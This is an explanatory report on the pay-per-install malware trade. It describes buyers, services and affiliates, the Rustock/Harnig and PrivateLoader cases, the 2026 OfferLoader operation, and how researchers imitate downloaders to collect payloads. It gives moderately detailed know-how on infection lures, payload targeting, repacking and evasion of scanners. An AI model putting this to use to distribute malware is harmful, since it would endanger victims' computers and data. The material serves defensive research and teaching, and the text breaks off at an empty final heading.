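# Pay-per-install markets: how malware spreads by purchase

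## What does it mean to buy infections instead of spreading them?

A pay-per-install (PPI) service is a criminal business that puts other people's malware on computers and charges for each machine. A customer hands over a program and a payment, and the program is soon running on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. The customer does not have to break into any computers or use malware that spreads by itself.

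Such services appeared in the mid-2000s, and the trade continues. *Untracked Nightmares* (Dudas, 2026) describes one that had operated for at least two years before Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated some infections that would normally have seemed too ordinary to pursue. In April 2025, European police announced that they had detained at least five customers of another service, Smokeloader, according to The Hacker News' *Europol Arrests Five SmokeLoader Clients* (2025).

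### The basic terms

Malware is software that an attacker installs on a computer without the owner's informed consent. Some malware steals from the owner, for instance by copying banking passwords, and some uses the computer to attack other people. Caballero, a computer scientist at the IMDEA Software Institute in Spain, explained in the magazine ERCIM News that an attacker can use the machine to send spam, flood a website with traffic or fake clicks on advertisements. A botnet is a set of infected machines that one operator controls, and most of these uses are profitable only when the botnet is large.

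An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Its operator uses the data or sells it, usually in packages that criminals call logs, each containing one victim's data. Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, gives StealC as a current example in its notice *Operation Endgame continues*.

The PPI trade depends on downloaders, also called loaders or droppers, which are small programs that fetch other programs and run them. Riehle's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Droppers* describes droppers as the first step in a chain of infection and lists Smokeloader among those that police shut down in May 2024. The program a downloader fetches is called the payload. It can be an infostealer, a spam program or even a second downloader, because the term means only that somebody else's software put the program there.

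### A worm and a bought botnet

A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next without a distributor. A standard example is Conficker, which appeared in late 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. In *Conficker Summary and Review*, written for ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, Piscitello (2010) classifies it as a worm because it replicated itself and used a network to travel. Microsoft wrote in a post about the outbreak that it did so "automatically, without human interaction".

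Zhang, Zhou and Chain (2014), in *Hybrid Epidemics*, reconstructed the first day of the outbreak, 21 November 2008. They used traffic sent to a large block of unused internet addresses. No legitimate traffic should arrive there, so a machine that contacts these addresses is probably looking for victims at random. They counted 430,135 infected addresses. Of the new infections, 84% appeared on a local network that already had an infected machine or on a network next to one. This is the pattern one would expect if infected computers were passing the worm to nearby machines, although the researchers had to assume which machine infected which, since nearness does not prove it.

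Conficker was a worm because it spread by itself, and it was also a botnet because early versions put each infected machine under its operator's control. Nobody had to pay for new infections, and they continued even after the operator lost control of the botnet. Dark Reading's *Microsoft: Conficker Worm Remains 'Ongoing' Threat* reports that the worm was still spreading, and was present on 1.7 million machines, more than two years after an industry group led by Microsoft had effectively shut down the machinery for commanding the botnet.

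Rustock, a spam botnet that ran from about 2006 until March 2011, grew differently. It stopped when Microsoft and law enforcement seized its control servers. In the week after the raid, Microsoft (2011) observed 1.6 million internet addresses with Rustock infections behind them. Atif Mushtaq, a researcher at the security company FireEye, reported that another piece of malware, Harnig, used to deliver Rustock, and that he rarely saw Rustock arrive any other way, according to eWeek's *Harnig Malware Botnet Also Shut Down After Rustock Raid* (2011). Harnig was a downloader, and Threatpost's *Harnig Botnet Returns, But Without Rustock* identifies it as pay-per-install malware.

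*Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011) is the main academic study of the trade. Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four services and collected the programs those services were distributing. One service offered the Rustock malware every day in August 2010.

That service may well be the business behind Harnig. eWeek gives Piptea as another name for Harnig, and The Register's *Malware ecosystem thrives thanks to pay-per-install fees* (2009) reports that a service called InstallsCash supplied Piptea to its distributors. Caballero and colleagues list InstallsCash as an earlier brand of the service that was distributing Rustock. However, *The Underground Economy of the Pay-Per-Install (PPI) Business* (Stevens, 2010) lists Harnig among the programs that Piptea downloaded, which would make them two separate programs.

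It is harder to establish whether Rustock's operators paid for these installs, and the victim's computer would look the same either way. Mushtaq did not rule out that one gang ran both Rustock and Harnig, in which case the installs were a transfer within a single business. But Threatpost reports that when Harnig came back in August 2011 without Rustock, its operators were giving up a source of income, which sounds more like losing a customer.

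A malware family that bought infections could still become widespread. In FireEye's ranking of the malware families it encountered most often between April and June 2010, Rustock came sixth, with 2.66% of the total, and Conficker came eleventh, with 2.48%. Caballero and colleagues, who reprint the ranking, found Rustock in the pay-per-install market but not Conficker.

Conficker grows by contact-driven spread. Each infected machine infects others directly, so the growth rate depends on how many machines are already infected. Rustock, if its operators paid for infections, grew by purchased reproduction, in which each new copy costs money and growth depends on the budget. A buyer who controls no machines can therefore start with thousands, but even an operator with a million machines gains no more this way without money. Someone still has to break into every machine that a service sells, so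 a buyer can grow no faster than the people who do this can deliver.

### Buyer, service, affiliate

Three parties make up the market. The buyer, known in research papers as the client, wants to get a program onto many machines. Smokeloader's customers recorded victims' keystrokes, among other things. Other buyers want to send spam, commit click fraud, or frighten people into paying for fake antivirus software.

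The service takes the buyer's money and payload. It writes and maintains the downloader, uses it to install payloads, and counts the installs. It sells by the install, meaning one confirmed run of the payload on one machine. In 2011, an install cost the buyer pennies.

An affiliate is a distributor who gets the service's downloader running on victims' machines and earns a fee for each one. Some services, which Caballero and colleagues call direct services, do this work themselves. The rest recruit affiliates, buy installs from them and resell those installs to clients. Affiliates tend to specialise in one method, such as hiding the downloader inside pirated programs on file-sharing networks or using websites that attack visitors' browsers. The Register compared the arrangement to Amway, the direct-selling company, because it relied on large numbers of ordinary people earning small fees.

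An affiliate may also be someone who already has a botnet and can sell installs on machines broken into long ago, including selling the same machine to several services. The affiliate then loses exclusive control of the machine, and its owner is more likely to notice something wrong and clean it. The roles therefore describe what a party does in a transaction, and one gang can hold more than one of them.

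Legitimate software companies also pay for installs, and the practice is not criminal in itself. Caballero and colleagues therefore used the "silent install", one made without the informed consent of the computer's owner, to distinguish the services they studied. Those services either performed silent installs or let their affiliates do so.

### How the work split into trades

A criminal working alone would have to write a program that antivirus software misses, get it onto a great many computers, keep his control servers online while companies and police try to remove them, and make money from the infected machines. These jobs call for different skills, and few people have all of them. Caballero and colleagues give this as the reason a specialist business grew up around each stage. Some businesses sell kits for building malware, some sell tools for disguising it, and others rent out servers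 whose hosts ignore complaints. Pay-per-install (PPI) services took over the job of getting malware onto computers.

The researchers offer this explanation as background. They measured what the services distributed and did not ask criminals why they had stopped doing everything themselves. But the explanation fits Rustock well. Its operators got machines from a specialist in infecting them and sent spam for people who had something to sell, much of it for unlicensed drugs. They needed to be good at running a botnet and could leave the infecting and selling to others. The Register (2011) reported that Rustock's output dipped when Spamit, an affiliate program that paid spammers to promote such goods, closed in October 2010, because Rustock had lost one of its main clients.

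This makes it easier to enter the malware business. A newcomer with a ready-made infostealer and a little money can infect victims without knowing how to reach them, and someone who knows only how to lure people into downloading things can earn money without writing malware. Even specialists seem to have underestimated how common this outsourcing had become. Vern Paxson of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the 2011 study, told MIT Technology Review (*Most Malware Tied to ‘Pay-Per-Install’ Market*) that at the outset he had not realized PPI might be the main way malware spreads.

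Specialisation also gives defenders a target, since many criminal operations may depend on the same supplier, as Caballero pointed out in ERCIM News. The police campaign Operation Endgame followed similar reasoning in 2026, when it described its target as the cybercrime "assembly line". That round of action went after StealC and Amadey, a program that loads more malware onto a machine.

The business model came from advertising. According to Stevens, who worked at the security company SecureWorks, the first PPI programs distributed adware, software that shows advertisements. An affiliate bundled the adware with another program on his website and collected a fee whenever a visitor installed the bundle. The Register names 180solutions, later Zango, as one company that worked this way. Groups with much more harmful programs then adopted the system nearly unchanged.

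The criminal version has no known founding date. Caballero and colleagues used archived web pages and forum advertisements to trace one service through several brand names back to 2005, which is the best evidence that these services arose in the mid-2000s. One of those brands claimed to have been in business since 2001, but that date comes from its own sales page.

### The break-in and the payload

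Descriptions of a malicious program usually include how it infects computers. The method is hard to identify when the buyer supplies the program and the affiliate chooses how to install it, usually without the buyer knowing how it was done. Caballero and colleagues argue that analysts should separate how someone broke into a machine from the malware the machine then hosts. They suggest that it may make no sense to sort malware by infection method, beyond asking whether a program spreads itself.

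Published accounts differ on how the Rustock botnet spread. The Register reported that it spread largely by "drive-by download", in which a compromised website installs software on a visitor's computer without asking. Mushtaq attributed its spread to Harnig. Other accounts say it grew through malicious emails that it sent itself.

The first two are easy to reconcile. If an affiliate's website installed Harnig and Harnig then fetched Rustock, someone studying the website would report a drive-by download and someone studying the infected computer would report Harnig. The emails are harder to reconcile with buying infections. A botnet that infects new computers through its own messages is partly spreading itself, and that part of its growth was not bought unless the messages carried a service's downloader.

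Analysts could learn how Conficker found new victims by reading its code. When malware spreads through purchased installs, its code may not show how it reaches victims, because affiliates handle the delivery. A different affiliate can deliver the same file by a different route the next week.

Confusing the break-in with the payload also makes measurements inaccurate. When Microsoft deliberately infected a test computer with Harnig, a wide variety of other unwanted software arrived within five minutes, and many of those programs were built to download still more. An analyst who attributed everything that computer did to one program would be describing malware that does not exist. Caballero and colleagues warn that reports can make this error by confusing a downloader with whatever it happened to install during one test. The error also distorts counts of how common each malware family is.

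When malware spreads by purchase, closing the security hole that one affiliate relies on doesn't stop the affiliates who use another. If defenders delete the payload but leave the downloader, the service can install the payload again. Studying a bought program's code also won't show how fast it will spread, because that depends on what its owner spends and what the affiliates can supply. Zhang and colleagues could at least try to work out Conficker's speed from its code.

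## How does one sale work, from order to payout?

Hammou, a malware analyst at Intel 471, a company that monitors cybercriminals, describes how a buyer orders installs in *PrivateLoader* (2022). The buyer sends a cryptocurrency payment and the payload, and specifies how many machines should run it and in which countries. The service then works until that many machines have run the payload.

Buyers generally pay first. Sophos' 2021 investigation *Fake pirated software sites serve up malware droppers as a service* found that most such services required a Bitcoin deposit before a customer could start. At one service, the customer then filled in a web form, chose which countries to target, and paid more for victims in the United States, Canada or Australia.

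In PrivateLoader, a downloader active since at least May 2021, the order next goes into a control panel. Intel 471 worked out the panel's features from the code of its web page (*PrivateLoader*, 2022). The panel lists each payload as a link to a file, with a status and the countries to target. A user can change the link or the countries later. The panel also counts total and unique installs for each payload. The bill probably depends on the unique installs, because Caballero and colleagues found that buyers pay only once for each machine, however often the payload runs there.

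Outsiders did not know at first which service owned PrivateLoader. The security company Sekoia later concluded that it belonged to a seller known as ruzki, according to The Hacker News' *PrivateLoader and Ruzki Pay-Per-Install Services* (2022). The web addresses ruzki gave buyers for tracking their install statistics overlapped with PrivateLoader's control servers. Ruzki's service has since closed. In *Hunting PrivateLoader*, Tavares found the same downloader behind another brand, InstallsKey, in early 2024.

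### Where the machines come from

Smokeloader's service appears to have been direct, meaning that it infected machines itself, since a Europol statement quoted by The Hacker News describes customers of a botnet run by someone called "Superstar". The operator of such a service can fill a new order by sending the payload to machines already in the botnet, without infecting new ones.

A service that uses affiliates gives each one either a copy of the downloader tagged with the affiliate's identifier or something that leads to the downloader. SpyCloud's *How the Threat Actors at SpaxMedia Distribute Malware Globally* describes the second arrangement at a service that was busy in early 2024. Website owners signed up as "publishers" and received code that added a download button to their pages, most of which offered pirated software or games. Visitors who clicked got malware from the service's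 buyers, whom it called "direct advertisers". These advertising terms make it easy for a site owner not to ask what the button delivers. Some publishers knew that they were spreading infostealers, but SpyCloud could not establish whether all of them did.

PrivateLoader also reached most of its victims through sites that claimed to offer pirated software. Sophos studied such sites and found that what a visitor received depended on who was paying at the time. One page could deliver malware from several buyers, and when a buyer had used up the downloads he had paid for, the network replaced his malware with another buyer's.

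Services also buy machines from one another. Hammou reports that the service GCleaner used PrivateLoader to spread its own downloader. Tavares reports that PrivateLoader's operator used Smokeloader to enlarge his botnet. Among the distinct files that Intel 471 saw PrivateLoader deliver, Smokeloader was the most common malware. Each program has therefore spread the other, but more than one group used Smokeloader, so different people may have been involved in each case.

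Some of the Smokeloader customers whom police questioned had resold the service at a markup (Arghire, 2025, *Europol Targets Customers of Smokeloader Pay-Per-Install Botnet*). An order can therefore pass through several people before it reaches a computer, and the person who placed it may not know how many.

### What the downloader reports

Once PrivateLoader is running on a victim's computer, it contacts its control server and requests a task. The request contains the computer's country and a region code built into that copy of the downloader. *Peeking into PrivateLoader* (Schwarz and Stone-Gross, 2022) lists 33 codes: one for the EU, two for the United States, and 30 that begin with "WW", which probably stands for worldwide. Hammou believes that the delivery network sends victims in each region the copy with the matching code.

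The server sends back links to the payloads set for that region and country. On 31 October 2021, for example, Intel 471 saw machines connecting from European countries receive an instruction to download and run Kronos, a program that steals online banking details. The server stopped sending this instruction the next day. Somebody may have bought a day's worth of European installs, but that is only a guess, because Intel 471 could see the deliveries but not the order.

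Operators can also reserve a payload for particular kinds of victim. PrivateLoader searches the computer for cryptocurrency wallets and for saved logins to banks and shops. At this stage, it records only whether they exist and doesn't copy them. The operators can then restrict a payload to computers where the search found something in a given category. This makes an install more valuable to someone distributing an infostealer, since a computer with no wallet and no saved logins may have little worth stealing.

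PrivateLoader downloads the payloads, runs them and sends back a report. Schwarz and Stone-Gross decoded one of these reports. It contained the region code, the identification numbers of eight payloads, and two readings of the victim's country, one from the internet address and the other from the computer's own settings. Both gave the United States. The second reading may help catch affiliates who route a machine's traffic through a country where installs earn a higher fee.

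The service can still use the machine after the first batch of payloads. One component of PrivateLoader starts whenever the user logs in, runs again every hour, and can fetch a new copy of the loader on command from the control server. So the service can fill next month's orders with machines infected this month, unless their owners have cleaned them.

### Who gets paid, and how often

The affiliate is paid last. In the services that Caballero and colleagues studied, the downloader sent the affiliate's identifier to the service only after fetching and running the buyers' programs, and the service then credited the affiliate. An affiliate therefore earns nothing from a download that antivirus software blocks. Sophos captured similar bookkeeping in 2021, when a dropper's first message to its control server included fields for the seller and the price.

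A service that takes deposits from buyers and pays affiliates after delivery holds the money in between. It can also charge for the same machine several times. Suppose that it pays an affiliate *c* for a machine and that *n* buyers each pay *p* for an install there. Before its other costs, the service keeps

*np* − *c*.

The service could in principle have collected eight fees for the eight payloads in the decoded PrivateLoader report while making only one payout. But there may have been fewer than eight buyers, since one customer may order several payloads and some may be the service's own. Hammou, for example, attributes RisePro, an infostealer that PrivateLoader distributed, to PrivateLoader's developers.

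Because a service can sell the same machine several times, it can profit even when *p* is lower than *c*. An affiliate can then buy installs cheaply and sell them back at the higher rate. Caballero and colleagues found signs of this. One affiliate of a service they call LoaderAdv spent four days as a customer of its rival GoldInstall, paying it to install his LoaderAdv downloader. A second LoaderAdv affiliate did the same through LoaderAdv itself, for a total of 20 hours.

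The researchers identified these people from the affiliate numbers inside the downloaders and did not see what anyone paid. They conjecture that the motive was arbitrage. They also suspect that a service could detect an affiliate reselling its own machines and would refuse to pay for the same install twice, which might explain why the second affiliate stopped so soon.

### The operation Unit 42 found in 2026

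The present-day case comes from Unit 42, which began by investigating infections at two unrelated organisations, a week apart, in April 2026. A user at one had downloaded what looked like a Bluetooth driver, and a user at the other had downloaded what looked like WinDirStat, a free program that shows what is filling up a disk. Both had searched for legitimate software and clicked on a result that criminals had pushed towards the top of the page, a practice known as search poisoning. Dudas reports that both downloads contained the same unnamed loader, which on its own looked like ordinary adware, and that it delivered the same three pieces of malware each time.

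Unit 42 tracks the group behind this as CL-CRI-1171 and calls the loader OfferLoader, because its code labels each payload slot an "offer". The code records whether an offer exists and whether it ran or failed. The fake driver carried affiliate number 2855 and the fake disk tool carried 3075, which suggests that two different distributors supplied the two victims. Before installing anything, the loader contacted a server that returned "ok" or "no". If the server returned "ok", the loader started all three offers and passed tracking details to each, which completed its role.

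After that, the three programs did not interact. Insomnia RAT is a remote access trojan, which lets its operator run commands on the victim's computer. ARKTunnel can also run files, but its main purpose is to pass network traffic through the machine. Docro Hijacker interferes with search results in Chrome so its operator can insert advertisements and collect referral fees. Each program had its own servers and its own way of communicating with them, which is the main evidence that they served separate customers. An infection in June 2026 installed two other programs, GCleaner and Socks5Systemz. If this is the same GCleaner that once spread through PrivateLoader, one installation service was probably using another again.

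The investigators found the second source of victims in the operation's tracking data. Its download links recorded the search term that had led each person there. Unit 42 decoded hundreds of these records and found that some of the search terms were titles of YouTube videos. It traced the titles to eleven channels that advised gamers on raising frame rates and fixing crashes. The advice was genuine, but links below the videos led to a "tool" or "optimization pack" that contained the loader. YouTube closed the channels after Unit 42 reported them.

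Together the channels had hundreds of thousands of subscribers and millions of views, but Dudas estimates that the two routes produced infections in the hundreds. He describes the total number of payloads delivered as indeterminate. One video he reproduces, on a channel with 18,700 subscribers, had 168 views in June 2026. The operation's servers also showed security scanners a harmless page, which helps explain why the operation attracted so little notice.

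The investigation found more than 10,000 distinct samples of the loader. This suggests a long-running business, but it is a poor measure of how many machines the group infected or how many buyers it had, because a service can produce a new file for every download. When Caballero and colleagues asked a service called Zlob for the same affiliate's downloader 27 times in a row, they received 27 different working files. In the 2026 case, Unit 42 saw the business from the victim's end. The affiliate numbers, the offers and the servers that logged installs all fit a pay-per-install service and would be hard to explain otherwise, but they don't show who paid whom or how much.

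The case shows how mixed a purchased batch of machines can be. The YouTube videos targeted young gamers, while the poisoned search results reached computers at companies, critical infrastructure operators and government bodies. A buyer with no preference about which machines to get could have ended up with access to both groups.

### What the buyer can't check

Someone who pays for an install may want exclusive use of the machine. An infostealer's operator, for instance, gains less from passwords that a competitor has already copied and sold. Caballero and colleagues saw no service try to provide exclusivity, and they doubt that one could. The service generally cannot know whether a rival's downloader is already on the machine, and the buyer would have great difficulty checking that the service had installed nothing else.

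The researchers ran a single LoaderAdv downloader on a computer in their laboratory. In less than ten minutes, it had installed the spam program Rustock, the infostealer Zbot, downloaders for the rival GoldInstall service and several other programs. Each GoldInstall downloader could bring in more malware for GoldInstall's customers. For more recent services, Hammou puts the number of malicious programs on a reused machine at tens to hundreds.

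This crowding creates a conflict of interest. Each additional install immediately earns the seller a fee but raises the risk that the owner cleans the computer and all the buyers lose it. Much of that loss would fall on earlier buyers, who have already paid the service. The service has some reason to hold back, because it cannot sell a machine again after the owner has cleaned it, but less reason than its customers would like. An affiliate who sells the same machine to several services may care even less, since each service pays him separately.

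Ransomware locks the victim's files and demands money, so the owner learns of the infection at once and the machine becomes useless to other customers. Pay-per-install services generally advise against it for this reason, according to Intel 471. In early November 2021, however, Intel 471 found two kinds of ransomware, LockBit and STOP Djvu, bundled with banking malware in files that PrivateLoader was delivering. By April 2022, Schwarz and Stone-Gross were listing STOP among the payloads PrivateLoader distributed. The operators either did not enforce the advice or had no practical way to do so, because a panel user can change the file a link points to after the order has started.

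The seller also doesn't promise that the malware will stay on the computer for any length of time. If the owner wipes the computer an hour after the payload runs, the buyer has still received what he paid for.

### Why buyers pay anyway

A buyer cannot take a dishonest service to court, but Hammou notes that the forums where services advertise also provide escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the seller has delivered. Escrow can protect a buyer against a seller who takes the money and disappears. It is less useful in a dispute about exclusivity, because the buyer would have trouble proving his complaint.

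The downloader's reports serve as proof of delivery, and a service can share the totals with buyers, as ruzki did. These totals are weak evidence by themselves because the service's own software produces them and sends them to the service's own server. But buyers often have a second count from the malware they are spreading. LummaC2, one of the infostealers spread through SpaxMedia, has a control panel where customers can review their infection statistics, according to SpyCloud. A buyer who pays for 1,000 installs and sees 600 new victims in the panel has grounds for complaint, although antivirus software may account for some of the gap. The panel doesn't show how many other programs were installed on the same machines.

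Public advertising gives buyers some protection, because a seller who keeps trading under one name can lose customers if its reputation suffers. Ruzki had advertised under the same names for more than a year by the time Sekoia identified its downloader. But a service with a bad reputation can adopt a new brand, and the business that Caballero and colleagues traced back to 2005 had rebranded repeatedly, though not necessarily for that reason. Some services also stay private, and Hammou counted the PrivateLoader service among them before its link with ruzki was known.

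Buyers can limit their losses by starting small or using several suppliers. Intel 471 saw the banking malware in bursts of about a day in the autumn of 2021 and suspected that its operators were testing PrivateLoader. SpyCloud used an identifier in the malware to follow one LummaC2 customer, who used SpaxMedia for many campaigns but also distributed the same malware through other networks.

A service that takes repeat orders has to keep customer records, which the police can seize. Investigators seized the customer database of Smokeloader's operator in May 2024 and, Arghire reports, used it to connect online nicknames with real people. They were still making arrests nearly a year later. Some of the suspects had assumed that the police were no longer interested in them.

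## How do researchers know what these services sell?

Pay-per-install services don't publish accounts, and most of what they make public is advertising. To learn more, analysts used to sign up as affiliates or read the forums where affiliates traded advice. Stevens described one forum that listed pay-per-install programs so affiliates could see which ones paid best and which paid reliably. These methods show what services offer their affiliates, but not which software the downloaders install.

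Researchers can learn more from the downloader, because if they imitate its messages, they should receive the buyers' programs. Caballero and colleagues did this from August 2010 to February 2011 and called their imitations "milkers".

### Posing as an infected machine

The researchers chose four services, which they call LoaderAdv, GoldInstall, Virut and Zlob, after looking through forums where such businesses advertised for affiliates. For each downloader, they wrote a program that sent the same network requests and saved whatever came back without running it. They also tried to leave out the message that reports a successful install, so that no affiliate would earn a fee from the research.

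Some downloaders collected files from fixed web addresses, and a milker for one of these took about a day to build and test. Others exchanged encrypted messages with a control server. Milkers for these took two to five days because the researchers had to extract and reuse parts of the downloader's code. During testing, the Zlob service banned one of the researchers' computers, so they continued from a different internet address.

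The services sell installs by country, so a milker that appeared to be in California would have received only the programs meant for American victims. The researchers therefore sent their requests through Tor, an anonymity network, and picked exit points in 15 countries with different advertised prices. This worked for three of the services, but they couldn't reach Zlob through Tor, probably because its operators had blocked Tor's publicly known exit points. They milked Zlob from rented Amazon servers in two countries instead, starting only in January 2011.

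| Service | Downloads | Distinct files | Milking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoaderAdv | 696,714 | 4,334 | August 2010 |
| GoldInstall | 361,325 | 4,488 | August 2010 |
| Virut | 4,841 | 72 | August 2010 |
| Zlob | 504 | 259 | January 2011 |

The paper reports 9,153 distinct files and a total of 1,060,895 downloads, about 2,500 fewer than the sum of the four rows. Each file was therefore downloaded about 116 times on average. The milkers made frequent requests from many countries at once, so they usually received a file they already had. A download in this study is one response to one request from the researchers, not a sale or an infection, so the total mostly reflects how many requests they made.

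The table also shows that the sample was narrow, since LoaderAdv and GoldInstall supplied more than 99% of the downloads. The researchers did not infiltrate every service. They started from forums that recruited affiliates, so they were unlikely to find a service that worked privately or did all its own infecting.

### Sorting the harvest by network traffic

The researchers then had to identify the files. Criminals constantly alter the contents of their files, so the researchers sorted the files by how they communicated.

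They ran each new file in GQ, a facility for running malware without harming anyone. Decoy servers inside the facility imitated websites and mail servers to prompt the program to contact its operator. Only domain name lookups reached the internet. Analysis software recorded the protocols and ports the program used and the domains or addresses it tried to reach. It also kept a small sample of the content. For web requests, this was the method and the parameter names but not their values, which change too often to be useful. For most other traffic, it was the first 16 bytes.

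The researchers grouped programs with identical features, merged similar groups by hand, and wrote a signature for each resulting group. They did this only for August 2010, when the milkers made 313,791 downloads, and ended up with 57 clusters. They found established names for 35 of them by looking for matching traffic in public repositories and malware reports. They call this naming step "painful" because security companies use different names for the same malware.

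The signatures identified 92% of the August downloads. The remaining files produced no traffic. The researchers examined 243 of them, which seemed to be corrupted and did not run, so about one download in twelve may not have worked. The same signatures matched 86% of downloads in September and 77% in October, as new buyers arrived and existing buyers changed their programs.

The signatures did much worse on distinct files, identifying only 36% of them. Caballero and colleagues doubt that this means much, since a single unidentified program could account for a large share of the failures if its owner altered it often enough. Still, the 57 clusters are a good inventory of what the services delivered most often, though less certain as a guide to rarer programs.

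A single cluster could also include several unconnected buyers, as with Zbot, a kit that many criminals bought separately. Conversely, one buyer may use more than one supplier. Of the 20 families that the milkers collected on the most days in August, seven came from at least two services.

The timing of deliveries gives some idea of what buyers wanted. Click-fraud programs were available almost continuously, while programs for flooding websites with traffic came and went. The researchers suggest that the flooding programs belonged to people who sold attacks to order and bought infected machines when they had a job. Three of LoaderAdv's 19 download addresses delivered only Rustock, while another switched between several customers' programs, including Zbot for 11 hours. Most malware families were also delivered more often to particular countries.

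### How often the files changed

Antivirus software can recognise a known file by its hash, a short value computed from the file's contents. Criminals evade this with packers, which rewrite a file so that its hash changes but its behaviour stays the same. The buyer usually repacks the payload, and the service repacks the downloader it gives to affiliates.

Caballero and colleagues found that malware families in the August harvest changed on average at least once every 11 days. The ten families they downloaded most, excluding kits, changed every 6.5 days on average. Securitysuite, a fake antivirus program, went through 100 different files that month, a new one about every nine hours. Hiloti, a downloader, changed more than once a day, and Rustock changed about every two days.

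Two families that were slow to change their files pull up the average for the top ten. One of them, an unidentified program, kept the same file for all 28 days that the milkers saw it. That figure is a minimum, since the researchers measured the rates within a single month. The median of the ten published rates, just under three days, better represents a typical popular program.

Blocking Securitysuite by its fingerprint would therefore have worked for only a few hours. The researchers had more success with signatures based on the content of a program's traffic, because repacking the program doesn't change that traffic. These signatures also lasted longer than lists of the domains the program contacted.

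One Securitysuite variant checked whether it was running on a virtual machine, the kind of simulated computer researchers use. It appeared when the ordinary version was not on offer. The researchers could identify it only because they also ran files on physical computers. In most other cases, using physical computers made little difference, so such evasion probably did not distort the 2010 results much.

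### One downloader's tree

The milkers never ran what they fetched, and the GQ facility normally blocked the connections a program would need to fetch more, so neither could show what happens on a victim's computer after the first delivery. To find out, the researchers ran the separate test in which a LoaderAdv downloader brought in Rustock, Zbot and a rival service's downloaders within ten minutes.

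For this test, the researchers let web traffic and control messages through to the internet at a limited rate, while a person watched and could stop the run. They drew a tree showing which program had downloaded and started which. A downloader with many branches is more likely to belong to a service that charges for each delivery than one with a single branch, which may exist only to deliver one family of malware.

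The paper's diagram shows 11 programs, including the original downloader, and omits several others for clarity. The slides for Caballero and colleagues' conference talk give the total as 12 downloaded programs and the time as under five minutes. This was one run of one downloader, so we can't infer from it how many such programs a typical victim's machine had.

### What an imitation can miss

Services can limit a payload to certain kinds of computer, so a researcher who always simulates the same kind may miss payloads meant for others.

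Labrèche, Mariconti and Stringhini (2022), in *Shedding Light on the Targeted Victim Profiles of Malicious Downloaders*, tested how much the victim's machine affects what a downloader installs. They ran real downloaders 151,189 times over 12 months on virtual machines that differed in country, Windows version, display language, keyboard layout and browsing history. They created each browsing history by opening the ten most popular sites in a category, such as games or news, before starting the downloader.

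Some malware families turned up more often with particular browser profiles, keyboard layouts or versions of Windows, and machines with one keyboard layout received fewer infections of a particular family. Labrèche and colleagues inferred the targeting from these differences without reading the downloaders' code, because a server may choose the payload where researchers can't see it. Their coverage also had gaps. For example, they could not get a connection in China and used Hong Kong instead. The 2011 study varied the country but not the rest of the machine's profile, so it may have missed payloads that buyers reserved for certain kinds of victim.

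Services have also become harder to fool, as Caballero and colleagues expected. In the 2026 case, Dudas found that the servers blocked most scanners by checking each visitor for a fresh tracking code from one of the lure pages. Surveys that rely on scanning therefore probably undercount the more careful services.

### Following PrivateLoader for months

Intel 471 followed a single service for much longer by imitating infected machines. Hammou says the company first noticed PrivateLoader in late July 2021, because one run delivered so many different payloads. Intel 471 began tracking it in early September. For each new copy of the loader, the company's software extracted the built-in settings and replayed the whole exchange with the servers, from first contact to payload delivery. It simulated infected machines in various countries and kept them passive to avoid alarming the operators.

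The most common deliveries after Smokeloader were Redline and Vidar, both infostealers. Hammou ranks the malware by number of distinct files, a count that repacking distorts. In August 2010, for example, the milkers downloaded Rustock 61,017 times and Securitysuite only 15,403 times, but they collected 15 distinct Rustock files and 100 distinct Securitysuite files because Securitysuite's owners repacked it more often. Repacking could also explain why Smokeloader ranks first in the PrivateLoader data, since a single web domain supplied 321 different Smokeloader files.

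The tracking is more useful for telling customers apart. Nine of the ten domains that supplied the most Smokeloader files had names based on "privacy tools", and the sites posed as sources of privacy software. Whoever ran them evidently relied heavily on PrivateLoader. But the sites stored their Smokeloader files in three groups, and PrivateLoader sent out links to only one. Intel 471 took this as a sign that the same people were also spreading the malware in other ways.

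Many payloads also contain a label that identifies a particular botnet or distributor. On 1 November 2021, the simulated machines received the banking malware Trickbot, Dridex and Danabot, often bundled in the same files. All three were new to PrivateLoader, as was Kronos, which had arrived the day before. Hammou concluded that one customer was probably behind the whole burst. The labels do not always show whether payloads came from the same customer. Danabot returned for a day in mid-November under a second affiliate number and in late February 2022 under a third, which could mean one returning customer or several separate ones.

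Intel 471 sells intelligence about cybercriminals, so it has a commercial interest in the threat looking serious. But its main finding has independent support from Schwarz and Stone-Gross, who worked at the competing company Zscaler and also found several criminal groups using PrivateLoader to spread ransomware, infostealers and banking malware. Tavares's *Tracking PrivateLoader* gives a partial view of the infected machines, which were spread worldwide, with a significant share in India. An imitation machine cannot provide this information, because it shows what a service sends, not how many people receive it.

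### The operators' own records

The best figures on affiliates come from *The Anatomy of an Attack* (Karthick M, Kundu and Ravi, 2025), an investigation for the security company CloudSEK into InstallBank and SpaxMedia, two linked services run from Pakistan. The figures come from logs that leaked after infostealers infected the operators' own computers.

Digital Terminal's *CloudSEK Uncovers $4.67M Malware Network Targeting Millions Worldwide* reports that the logs contained administrators' passwords, payment histories and internal messages. CloudSEK also obtained InstallBank's ledger of affiliates and payments, which a flaw in the service's website had exposed. InstallBank had operated since 2018 and was offline by August 2025. SpaxMedia opened in 2022, closed briefly in 2024 and returned in early 2025 as Installstera, with the same code and users. SpyCloud had already studied SpaxMedia from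 outside, but the leak let CloudSEK see the payouts.

The records list 5,239 registered affiliates and 3,883 sites that distributed malware, along with 449 million clicks and 1.88 million installs. Between May and October 2020, the network paid affiliates $130,560.53, an average of $0.0693 per install. About 67% of payments went through Payoneer, a regulated online payment company, and 31% were in Bitcoin. Investigators could have learned a good deal about the business from Payoneer's records.

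Payouts and installs were concentrated in a small part of the network. The top affiliates received more than 45% of the payouts, and 383 domains that stayed active for over a year produced 85% of the installs. If those domains are among the 3,883 sites, they make up about a tenth of them. Six months of payouts divided equally among all the registered affiliates would come to about $25 each, but many affiliates probably joined later or never delivered anything, so this average doesn't show what a working affiliate earned.

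Leaks like this one are rarely so informative. Intrinsec's *Pakistani freelancers building cracking websites for stealer-delivery* also draws on a log from an infected computer, whose owner was probably a freelance web developer. The main evidence was a screenshot of his Skype window, which showed that he belonged to a chat group named after InstallPP, a service that paid commission according to the victim's country and operating system. It also showed a message about changing something on websites that offered pirated software. Intrinsec suspects that he used InstallPP on such sites, but the screenshot shows no payments or install counts.

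### Which years do the numbers cover?

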